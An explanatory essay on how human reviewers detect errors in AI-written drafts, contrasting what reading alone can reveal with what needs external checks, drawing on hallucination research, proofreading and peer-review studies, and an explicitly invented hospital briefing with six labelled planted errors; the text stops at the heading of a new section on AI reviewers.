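# Which AI errors reviewers can detect by reading, and which need external checks

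## What reviewers of AI output are asked to catch

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. Hospitals, law firms, software teams and government offices use such models to draft reports, summaries, letters and code. Commonly, a person reads, edits and signs the draft before it is used, and by signing takes responsibility for its content as well as its wording. How much assurance the signature gives depends on which errors a person can find by reading and which can be found only by comparing the draft with something else.

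### Why fluent text can be false

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, and these errors disappear as models grow. Millions of labelled photographs can teach a program to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from a picture, because birthdays follow no pattern.

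Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this intuition into a proof. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of plausible errors picked at random, and they use the language model itself as the examiner: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then show that

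err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that it misclassifies. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text. The last two terms are usually small. A person's birthday, for instance, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones, at roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies them. A simplified setting gives a more concrete bound. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

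The proof covers pretraining only. Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual scoring makes this harder because most tests give a point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. A ranking by accuracy alone puts the older model ahead. Error rates have since fallen. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported a 4.2% rate for an unreleased Google model on a different, more recent test. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

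A lower error rate does not make the remaining errors easier to see. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports what three popular chatbots answered when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning"; the other two gave different titles, one placing the degree at Harvard in 2005 and the other at MIT in 2007. All three gave the wrong title and year, but each answer looks exactly like a correct one.

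In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) note that earlier models often produced nonsense, which made their errors easier to spot. Current models are fluent by default, and Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that sounding plausible therefore doesn't usefully distinguish good answers from bad ones. A false statement made without a hedge gives the reader no cue to check it. Reviewers trained on human drafts may have relied on such cues without noticing, since a colleague's clumsy paragraph sometimes does mean they were unsure of the facts.

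### Two kinds of check, and how to score them

In a reading check, a reviewer inspects an output using only the output itself and what they already know. An external check compares the output with something else, such as a source, a register, a recalculation, a test run or a measurement. Looking up a cited article in a library database is an external check, and so is running a piece of code or counting the entries in an incident log. The distinction doesn't depend on effort, so a reviewer can spend a day rewriting every sentence of a report and still have done only a reading check.

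Researchers score reviewers with two numbers. The detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Suppose a report makes 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer flags 12, including 7 of the wrong ones. The detection rate is 70%, the miss rate is 30%, and the false alarm rate is 5 out of 90, or about 6%. Both numbers are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who flags every statement has a detection rate of 100%.

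To compute a detection rate, experimenters have to know how many errors a text contains, and nobody knows that for an ordinary document. They therefore plant errors in the text themselves. If the planted errors are cruder than the ones models make, the experiment will overstate how well reviewers catch model errors.

Errors can also be divided into commissions, which are wrong content in the output, and omissions, which are missing content that should be there. A reviewer can underline a commission, but to notice an omission, they need an idea of what belongs in the document, from memory or from the source.

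### Hallucination, intrinsic and extrinsic

A model's false statements are usually called "hallucinations", a term whose meaning has shifted. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers on automatic summarization then applied it to any passage in a summary that the input document does not support.

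*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations in summaries into two kinds. One of its examples is a BBC article about how the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith became his party's candidate for mayor of London. The article names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it wrongly combines words from the article. Another system wrote of "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic hallucination because no Nigel appears in the article.

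The slightly different wording that became standard comes from the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). An error is intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor refutes it. For example, if the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source does not mention, the addition is extrinsic.

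An extrinsic statement may well be true. One system correctly dated the London election to 2016, a year that appears nowhere in the article, and the journalist who wrote the human summary had added the same date. But in 2020, Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge each summary of 500 articles and found that over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong. The systems they tested are long obsolete, so the percentage is a poor guide to current ones. Reviewers can still settle an intrinsic error by checking the source, but they have to look elsewhere to check an extrinsic statement.

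*HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, has since redefined an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's training data. This may suit developers, but reviewers in a hospital or a law firm can hardly apply the definition because they have no access to the training data. The older definition, which refers only to the source in hand, is more useful for checking drafts. Researchers also disagree about the term "hallucination" itself. Kim and colleagues recommend defining it narrowly, as a confident or plausible error, but only 35% of the 91 papers they audited with "hallucination" in the title defined it that way.

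Even in its clearest form, the split sorts only statements that are present, so it has no place for omissions, and misspellings and wrong sums fit it badly. Sorting errors by where the evidence against them lies (in the text, in the reader's knowledge, in the source or in the world) covers all of these.

### A sample briefing

The following briefing and the hospital in it are invented. The briefing imitates a draft that a model might write for a hospital board, and it contains six planted errors. Readers can try a reading check by marking what they find before reading the list below the briefing.

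> **Preventing falls among inpatients: briefing for the board (invented example).** The hospital recorded 214 inpatient falls last year: 96 on medical wards, 71 on surgical wards and 57 on wards for older people. The rate was 5.6 falls per 1,000 occupied bed days, against a UK average of 4.6. The falls group proposes a nurse-led programme with three parts: an alert sign at the bedside, supervison of patients in the bathroom, and a video and booklet that a physiotherapist goes through with each patient aged 60 or over. The evidence for this approach is encouraging. The 6-PACK trial, which randomised 24 acute wards in six Australian hospitals, found that a nurse-led package including alert signs and bathroom supervision cut fall injuries by about a third. Hallam and Pryce (2019, Journal of Acute Ward Nursing) found that alert signs alone reduced night-time falls by 18%. In a randomised trial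 with 1,206 older inpatients, video and written education with follow-up from a health professional more than halved the rate of falls among patients with intact cognition. The falls group recommends that the board approve the programme for all wards from April.

The six errors are these.

1. "Supervison", in the second paragraph, is a misspelling. It is the least typical of the six, since current models seldom misspell.

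2. The falls on the three groups of wards add up to 224, and the briefing gives a total of 214. The text is enough to show that something is wrong. It does not show which of the four numbers to correct, and for that a reviewer would need the incident log.

3. The UK average is a plausible wrong figure. *Preventing Patient Falls Overnight Using Video Monitoring* puts it at 6.63 falls per 1,000 occupied bed days, citing earlier UK data. With that number in place the hospital's 5.6 is better than average, and the briefing's opening argument collapses.

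4. The 6-PACK trial is real, and the briefing misdescribes its result. A false account of a source that does exist is a misstatement. Barker, Morello and colleagues (2016), in *6-PACK programme to decrease fall injuries in acute hospitals*, followed 31,411 patients. The wards with the programme used its measures about three times as much as the other wards did, yet the rate of fall injuries was 0.96 times that of the other wards (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.27), which is no detectable difference. The number of wards, the hospitals and the contents of the package are all correct in the briefing. Nor would the false result strike a specialist as odd. An earlier observational study at a single hospital had suggested that 6-PACK reduced injuries, and Dykes, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Patient-Centered Fall-Prevention Tool Kit to Reduce Falls and Injuries*, reported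 34% fewer injurious falls with a different set of tools, in a study without randomisation.

5. Hallam and Pryce (2019) is a fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. The journal is made up as well. The names, the year and the modest 18% are all unremarkable, and a reviewer who does not search for the article has little reason to doubt it.

6. The last study is real and the sentence about it is accurate, but the briefing omits an adverse result. About a quarter of the patients in that trial had cognitive impairment. Bunn, Dickinson and colleagues (2014), in *Preventing falls among older people with mental health problems*, report that among these patients falls became more frequent with the full education programme than with usual care. The hazard ratio was 1.48, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 2.53, so chance could explain the rise. A board that is about to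 give the programme to every patient aged 60 or over would still want to know of it. The words "with intact cognition" are the only trace of the problem in the briefing. Even a reviewer who looked up the abstract of the trial, *Patient education to prevent falls among older hospital inpatients* (2011), would find the briefing's sentence confirmed. The abstract does report that overall fall rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but it gives no separate figures for the patients with cognitive impairment.

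## Sorting errors by where the evidence against them lies

From the text alone, a reader could confirm only two of the six errors in the sample briefing, the misspelling and the wrong total. The evidence against the other four is outside the text. The table below sorts errors by where a checker can find that evidence.

| Where the evidence lies | Example | Question that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
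| In the text itself | Ward figures of 96, 71 and 57 beside a total of 214 | Do the parts agree with one another, and with the rules of spelling, grammar and arithmetic? |
| In the reader's knowledge | "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau" | Does this fit what I already know? |
| In the source the text was made from | A trial credited with a reduction in injuries that it did not find | Does the source support this statement as worded? |
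| In a register or the world | A cited article that nobody wrote | Does the thing exist, and does an independent record, test or measurement give the same value? |
| In a list of what should be there | No mention of more frequent falls among patients with cognitive impairment | What must a document of this kind contain, and is each item present? |

"Source" here covers both a document someone gave the model to summarise and any work the draft cites. The Trudeau example comes from *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), in which ordinary readers marked problems in paragraphs of news text.

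Even when the evidence against an error is in the text, it can be hard to put together. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) deals with argument graphs, diagrams that link claims to the reasons for and against them. A checker can find some of the defects it covers by looking at a single element, others only by comparing two elements, and one kind only by following every chain of links. Errors in prose differ in much the same way. A reader can spot a misspelling from one word, but will notice a contradiction between pages 3 and 40 only if they remember page 3 when they reach page 40.

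To find omissions, a checker needs a list of what should be present, and that list can have gaps. The argument-graph paper also tests a program that compares each graph with a schema, a formal description of the properties a graph must have, and concludes that any property missing from the schema goes unchecked. A hospital has the same problem if its template for board papers has no line for adverse results in subgroups.

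### The same error before different readers

Where the evidence against an error lies can depend on the reader. The briefing gives an incorrect UK average of 4.6 falls per 1,000 bed days. A falls specialist who has worked with the national figure for years would recognize the error from memory, but most board members would need to check a published record.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical analysis of how lay people can choose between rival specialists, calls a statement esoteric if a person cannot judge its truth from their own knowledge, and exoteric if they can. Goldman cautions that a statement's status can change. The statement that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 was esoteric to ordinary people in 2000, who could only have guessed, but anyone in the street there on the day will be able to tell whether it is true. Goldman also separates statements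 that a novice doesn't understand from statements that a novice understands but cannot assess. The second kind is probably more dangerous in a review. A board member who has never met the term "hazard ratio" knows that they need help with it, but can easily read a rate of 4.6 falls without realising that they need help to assess it.

How many errors a reviewer can detect by reading depends on the reviewer as well as on the draft. Experts notice more errors, but only within their own field, and even there they miss some. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) assembled 4,000 Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, with a model's answer to each. They assigned one expert to each field, and the experts still checked the reference answers against books, atlases and encyclopedias.

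### When a false statement looks like a true one

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the limit on what reading can do:

posterior odds of error = prior odds of error × P(appearance | false) / P(appearance | true)

The prior odds are the odds that a statement is wrong before anyone reads it. "Appearance" means everything a reader takes in from the page, interpreted using what they already know. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how often false statements have that appearance divided by how often true ones do.

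In a hypothetical list of 40 references, 2 are fabricated, so the prior odds that any one of them is fabricated are 1 to 19. If 10% of fabricated references have a garbled journal title, compared with 1% of genuine ones, the likelihood ratio for a garbled title is 10. A garbled title then raises the odds to 10 to 19, a 34% chance of fabrication, which is high enough to justify checking the reference. If the fabricated references instead look exactly like the genuine ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and each reference still has a 5% chance of being fabricated no matter how long the reader looks at it.

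If a reader in that position flags references anyway, the flags don't help identify the fabricated ones. Someone who flags 30% of the list will, on average, flag 30% of the fabricated references and 30% of the genuine ones. The detection rate equals the false alarm rate, whatever rule the reader follows. Reading more carefully helps only when true and false statements differ in a way the reader can notice.

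A reader's knowledge can provide evidence that an article is fabricated. Suppose a specialist who has heard of 80% of the genuine articles on falls finds one they don't recognize. A genuine article would be unfamiliar to them 20% of the time and a fabricated one always would be, so fabricated articles are five times as likely to be unfamiliar. This ratio of 5 raises the chance that the article is fabricated from 5% to about 21%. Every article is unfamiliar to a lay reader, so the ratio stays at 1 and the chance stays at 5%.

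This argument connects with Kalai and colleagues' account of why models make errors, because a reviewer who checks by reading faces much the same task as the model in their proof. Some errors break a rule that a reader can apply even when the model applies it badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though any reader can see that there is one. With an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, neither the model nor the reader has a rule to apply. This makes the model more likely to be wrong, which raises the prior odds of an error, and leaves the reader without a cue, which brings the likelihood ratio down to 1.

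A later model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly. If rule-breaking errors decline faster than arbitrary ones, readers will be able to detect a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

The two arguments do not fit together perfectly. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier bound for models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text. As *Innovation* (2026) restates it, such a model's hallucination rate roughly equals the "missing mass", the probability belonging to facts that the training text does not contain. But Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear more than once, such as references to books and articles, yet models have fabricated references. Arbitrariness therefore explains invented birthdays better than invented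 articles, although a reader who doesn't already know the facts is no more able to detect one than the other.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing how an answer is presented makes its errors easier to spot. Raters read a model's explanations and judged whether its answers were right. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that were easy and hard to judge without the explanation, so guessing earns 0.5. Rewriting the explanations in simpler language, in a more professional style or as numbered steps gave no consistent improvement. On school arithmetic, rewriting lowered the score for all three models whose explanations they rewrote, by up to 0.08. Making the model sound unsure when its own confidence was low typically raised the score by less than 0.02.

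Information from outside the explanation did help, but the kind that helped depended on the subject. In mathematics, comparing the answer with other attempts at the same problem exposed inconsistencies and raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, that comparison did not reliably help. The score rose consistently only when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones, which raised it by 0.03 to 0.09. Zhu and colleagues also found that the most accurate of seven models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters had more trouble with their wrong answers.

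Most of the raters were small language models, which limits what the study shows about people. In its one human experiment, 19 students correctly judged 84% of answers to competition problems when they saw only the answer, and 81% when they also saw the explanation. The difference is too small to show that explanations mislead people, but there is no sign that they help.

### What additional readers can find

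Organisations often respond to missed errors by adding another reviewer. Suppose a draft contains N errors, a share a of them is visible, and each reader independently finds each visible error with probability d. On average, k readers together then find

N × a × (1 − (1 − d)^k)

The term (1 − d)^k is the chance that all k readers miss a given visible error. With 20 errors, a = 0.4 and d = 0.6, eight errors are visible. One reader finds 4.8 of them, two find 6.7, three find about 7.5 and five find 7.9. No number of readers finds more than 8. (The value 0.6 is only for illustration; measured rates for proofreaders vary with the kind of error.)

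Infinitely many readers would thus catch 3.2 more errors than one reader, whereas one reader plus an external check that exposed half of the 12 hidden errors would catch 6 more.

The curve has some empirical support. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) found that a model of this type fitted 11 studies in which users or evaluators looked for faults in software designs. As in proofreading, each additional person found fewer new problems than the last.

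Two readers can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, considers one reader who finds A misprints and another who finds B, with C in common. He estimates that neither found (A − C)(B − C)/C misprints. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, built a combinatorial model to work out how well the estimate performs. In the example above, each reader finds 4.8 errors on average and they share 2.88, so the formula gives 1.28 errors left. That is correct for the visible errors, but the draft also contains the 12 others, so 13.28 errors remain in total.

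The gap arises because Polya assumes that a reader is equally likely to notice every misprint. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a page for volunteers who correct scanned books, warns that the formula underestimates the remaining errors when some are harder to find than others. Errors that reading cannot reveal are the extreme case, because a reader has no chance of finding them. Two reviewers who list mostly the same errors may conclude that the draft is nearly clean, although the overlap is evidence only about the kinds of errors they can see.

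Readers tend to miss the same errors, even among the visible ones. Suppose four of the eight are easy and four are hard, and each reader finds an easy one with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6 and one reader still finds 4.8, but three readers find 6.6 instead of 7.5. The chance that two readers both miss an error, averaged over all eight, is (1 − d)² plus the variance of d across errors, or 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Two readers therefore leave 2 visible errors, but Polya's formula would give 0.4.

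Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed the theory of such coincident failures for software. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains why versions of a program written by separate teams fail on the same input more often than engineers had hoped. Some inputs are harder than others, so the versions' failures cannot be independent, even if the teams never met or copied from one another. The problem grows with the variation in difficulty.

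AI reviewers can share blind spots too. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports how well two models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, detected 145 verified errors in manuscripts. Given only the text, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, and Qwen2.5-VL found 28%. Neither found any of the errors that reversed a trend, with or without the figures, so adding the second model as a reviewer would not have helped with those errors. Both models are well behind today's best. Newer models may do better on reversed trends, but they could still share other blind spots.

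The likelihood ratio also applies to agreement between reviewers. Goldman shows that if a second reviewer is just as likely to agree with the first when a claim is false as when it is true, the second opinion adds no evidence, even if the second reviewer sometimes disagrees. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about opinions that are not independent is false in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The point about equal probabilities is narrower and follows from arithmetic, so a manager can use it without settling that dispute. According to Goldman, a second opinion can add evidence if the second person reaches the conclusion by a separate route, as two eyewitnesses do, or examines the first person's reasons and looks for objections that the first never considered. A reviewer who initials a page that a colleague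 has already approved may do neither.

Readers with different knowledge are a partial exception because they raise the ceiling. If a pharmacist joins a falls specialist and can see three errors that the specialist could not, the ceiling in the example rises from 8 to 11. Another falls specialist would barely change it.

### How published taxonomies divide errors

Most taxonomies of model errors sort them by content or by relation to a source. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had annotators compare 2,250 machine-written summaries with the source news articles and assign errors to seven types: a wrong relation, a wrong person or thing, a wrong circumstance such as a date, a pronoun with the wrong antecedent, a false link between statements, material absent from the article, and grammar too broken to understand.

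A reviewer can't tell from an error's FRANK type where to look for the evidence against it. In one example, a COVID-19 vaccine is approved in 2019, which most adults will remember is impossible. FRANK classifies this as naming the wrong thing, because the article was about an Ebola vaccine. If the summary had instead named the wrong little-known laboratory, the type would be the same, but nearly every reader would need the article to notice the error.

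Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that the typology was complete because about 1% of the errors fell outside its seven types. But their annotators judged only the sentences in each summary, so they could not record omissions.

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, built FAVA-Bench from chatbots' answers to factual questions, which have no single source document to check against. Its six types of error are wrong entities, wrong relations, sentences that evidence contradicts outright, invented things, subjective statements and unverifiable ones. They come closer to sorting by evidence, since they observe that one reference is usually enough to check a wrong entity, while checking an invented one requires searching several. However, they exclude errors of arithmetic and logic, which make up much of what a reader could detect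 from the text alone. Their annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, and 60% of the time on the exact type. *PFME* (2024) criticises the types as subjective and regroups them into errors that evidence can refute and information that evidence can neither support nor refute.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a meta-study of hallucination detection, compare these and many other test sets. In their framework a statement is supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to some stated evidence, which may be a given source, retrieved documents or world knowledge at a certain date. This covers two rows of the table at the start of this section, the source and the world, and it does so more exactly than the table. The framework has no place for the reader. One of the test sets they describe, RAGTruth, does label errors as "evident" or "subtle", but what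 is evident to a pharmacist may be subtle to a lawyer. (Belikova and Rykov also class FAVA-Bench as synthetic, meaning that researchers planted the errors. Mishra and colleagues planted errors only in the data that trained their detector; the benchmark itself consists of real model output.)

Narrower schemes cover particular kinds of document. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) sorts errors by content, with categories such as fabricated citations and failures to combine several papers. *HALLMARK* (2026) ranks 14 types of faulty citation by how much looking up each requires.

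The closest precedent for sorting by evidence is the study that supplied the Trudeau example. Dou and colleagues asked readers to use ten labels, including "Self-Contradiction", "Encyclopedic" for claims the reader knows are wrong, and "Needs Google" for claims the reader would have to look up. They did not count "Needs Google" as an error, because a reader who has to search does not yet know whether the claim is false. The label was most common in news written by people, so a passage full of claims that nobody can judge by reading may simply be well informed.

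Sorting errors by where the evidence lies gives a developer less help than sorting by content type in finding out why a model went wrong, and it ignores how serious an error is. Because the share of errors that can be detected by reading depends on the reader, two organisations can compare their counts only if they also report who did the reading.

### Hard cases

A claim that is merely improbable does not fit neatly into any row. If a briefing reports that a new alarm cut patient falls by 80%, an experienced nurse will doubt it from her own knowledge, but will need the trial report or the incident log to establish whether it is wrong. Improbability is a reason to check a claim. A reviewer who deletes improbable claims without checking them will remove true findings along with false ones.

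Sometimes the false version is more believable than the true one. A specialist who remembered the encouraging earlier study of 6-PACK might well question an accurate account of the trial and accept the briefing's false one. The likelihood ratio is then below 1, and a reading check makes the reviewer more confident in the error. The same can happen with popular misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues point out that models can pick these up from their training text. The reader may have picked them up from the same sources.

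Sources can be wrong, so a faithful summary may still be false. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat support from a source and agreement with the world as separate properties. Which one a reviewer must check depends on what the reviewer is signing for. A clerk who certifies a summary of a witness statement vouches only that the summary matches the statement, while a board acting on the same facts needs to know whether the witness was right.

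Apparent contradictions can be harmless. An Arabic text may date a battle in both the Islamic and Gregorian calendars, and Bekhouche and colleagues told their annotators to accept both dates if they refer to the same event. Reviewers therefore need some background knowledge to interpret even evidence that is in the text. When the main answer is right but the quotation supporting it is false, Bekhouche and colleagues mark only the quotation. A single sentence can also contain several claims, each with its evidence in a different place, so errors have to be sorted claim by claim.

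Other statements have no evidence available to reviewers. Mishra and colleagues give the example that the footballer Messi enjoys singing to his family in his free time. No register records this, so a reviewer can only ask where it came from or take it out. A forecast can't be checked either until its date arrives. Their example of a subjective statement, that Messi is the best player in the world, falls outside the table because no record or measurement could show it to be false. A reviewer can check such a statement only if the draft attributes the opinion to someone, by finding out whether that person expressed it.

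## Errors visible in the text, and how often readers miss them

Readers miss many errors that they could detect from the text alone. Psychologists measure how many by planting errors in short passages and asking people to proofread them.

Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, tested 48 adults, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 64 to 79. Each read four passages of about 350 words, each containing 24 planted errors: eight misspellings ("graeter danger"), eight errors of grammar ("it plaster itself on the mountain") and eight errors of meaning. For the errors of meaning, Shafto either replaced a word with a wrong one, such as "moon" for "sun", or swapped two words, putting "smokers" where "nonsmokers" belonged. Participants had seven minutes per passage, which is ample time to read it.

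In two of the passages, participants had to find the errors themselves. They found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors. Meaning errors do the most harm in a briefing or report, because a reader who misses one may believe something false.

Participants could often correct the errors they had trouble finding. In the other two passages, bold italics marked each error, and the success rate for meaning errors rose by 37 percentage points, to about 76%. The rate rose by 16 points for spelling errors and 19 for grammar errors. More than half of the failures on meaning errors when the errors were unmarked therefore came from not noticing the error rather than not knowing how to correct it.

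The older adults did as well as the younger ones on spelling, but worse on grammar and meaning. In both groups, people with larger vocabularies did better. The time they spent reading or writing each day made no reliable difference.

### Why errors that span several words are harder

A reader can reject "graeter" in any sentence because it isn't a word. "Moon" is a word, so to see that it is wrong in a particular sentence, the reader has to identify it, recall its meaning, combine that meaning with the surrounding words and notice that the result makes no sense.

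In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) set out these steps and tested both kinds of error. In one experiment, people looked for misspellings that produced non-words, such as "trcak" for "track". In the other, they looked for misspellings that produced real words that didn't fit, such as "trial" in a sentence about runners training behind a school. Readers caught 89% of the non-words and 81% of the wrong words, and wrongly flagged between 2% and 4% of the correct sentences. The gap is smaller than Shafto's, perhaps because each sentence stood alone and a third of them contained an error, which made the task easier.

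Schotter and colleagues also tracked readers' eyes as they read sentences without errors. People normally spend longer on a word they don't expect from the context. This effect grew when the readers were looking for wrong words, but not when they were looking for non-words. They adjusted how deeply they read to suit the errors they expected. If office reviewers do the same, those who see review as catching typos will check an AI draft's spelling but pay little attention to its meaning.

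Errors of meaning also take more attention to find. Shafto cites earlier experiments in which background noise made people worse at finding errors that depend on context, but not at finding misspellings. The wrong total in the sample briefing takes this extra attention, because a board member will discover it only by adding up the ward figures.

### How fluent text hides errors

Readers look less closely at words they expect. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, planted 40 misspellings in a 14-page biography of Al Gore adapted from Wikipedia. They wrote two versions of the sentence around each misspelling, one in which the preceding words made the misspelled word easy to guess ("solar systim") and one in which they didn't ("cosmos systim"). Students who read for both errors and content found about 86% of the misspellings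 in the unpredictable words and about 80% in the predictable ones. The rate was lowest, at 77%, when the word was predictable and the wrong letter fell in an unstressed syllable.

The purpose of reading had a larger effect. Harris and Perfetti told a different group of students that they were taking part in a study of reading comprehension, and added a note asking them to circle any errors they noticed. These students found 71% of the misspellings, compared with 83% in the first group. The 71% excludes 14 of the 63 students, who circled nothing. Counting them as having found no errors lowers the rate to about 55%.

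Harris and Perfetti also repeated ten words in the text ("but but") and left out ten. The first group found about half of each kind of error. The group reading for comprehension found about a third, again not counting the students who circled nothing.

A board member reading a briefing for its content is more like the comprehension group than the proofreaders. The predictability result may also matter for AI drafts, because models tend to produce likely words, which give readers few surprises to slow them down. But the experiment used misspellings, which current models seldom produce. It shows that readers check a word's spelling less closely when they expect the word. It does not show whether they also overlook a wrong name or figure more often in a predictable sentence.

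Better evidence on wrong names comes from the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the ark. They had read the question aloud, so they had not skipped the name. Readers do notice an unrelated name, such as Nixon. The usual explanation is that readers accept a word if it roughly fits the sentence. Moses fits because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure whose story involves water.

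Readers can also miss a wrong word because it sounds like the right one. Schotter and colleagues cite studies in which readers missed "mail" in place of "male" more often than they missed "mile", which is just as wrong but sounds different.

Language models tend to make errors of the Moses kind because they generate words that fit the context. The earlier example, "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau", gives the wrong name, but it is a prime minister's name and so fits the phrase. Most readers know who Trudeau is and could catch the error, but some will miss it because they don't use what they know.

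Readers may also become less alert when errors are rare. Ahr (1959), in *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, gave 216 students a 15-page text about the geography of Canada. Six groups of 36 students received versions with different numbers of typing errors. Over the first ten pages, they found these shares:

| Planted errors per five pages | Share found |
|---|---|
| 6 | 71% |
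| 9 | 73% |
| 15 | 78% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 60 | 85% |
| 120 | 79% |

Ahr's explanation is that people who see few errors come to expect few, and are then less ready to notice one. The number of false alarms did not rise or fall steadily with the number of errors.

A weakness of Ahr's experiment is that everyone in a group read the same version of the text, so a few unusually difficult typos could lower a whole group's result, especially in the version with only six errors per five pages. The group with 15 errors per five pages found 87% of them in the first five pages but 70% in the next five, though the density had not changed. For the last five pages, Ahr gave most of the students a new density. The groups then found on average 75% of the errors when there were six, 74% when there were 30 and 80% when there were 120, and the differences were not statistically significant.

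Other tasks show more clearly that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Ahr describes a study in which people watching a simulated radar screen detected 46% of the targets when 10 appeared per hour, and 88% when 40 did. In another, people checking dial settings found about 81% of the wrong ones when fewer than 2% were wrong, and 95% when 21% were.

A good AI draft may contain one serious error in ten pages, a much lower rate than any Ahr tested. Shafto's passages had an error about every 15 words, and Harris and Perfetti's text had about four on each page. If readers are less alert when errors are rare, they would catch a smaller share of the errors in such a draft than in these experiments, but the data don't show how much smaller.

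### What expert reviewers find

Proofreaders in these experiments needed only ordinary knowledge of the language and the world. Two experiments at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, tested experts with far more knowledge.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted for publication and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made much difference to this number.

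Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent the papers in turn to 607 reviewers. Before the second paper, some reviewers attended a training workshop, others received a self-teaching package, and a control group had no training. Training had only small effects. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

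The error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

These rates of between a quarter and a third may understate what the reviewers noticed. A peer reviewer writes an opinion on whether a paper deserves publication, and may leave out a flaw that seems minor beside another. But the editor has only the written report to go on, so a flaw that a reviewer noticed but didn't mention will reach print as easily as one that nobody saw. The same applies to a manager who receives a colleague's comments on an AI draft. Asking for a list of every error found, instead of a general opinion, would at least prevent these omissions.

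### How many errors AI reviewers find

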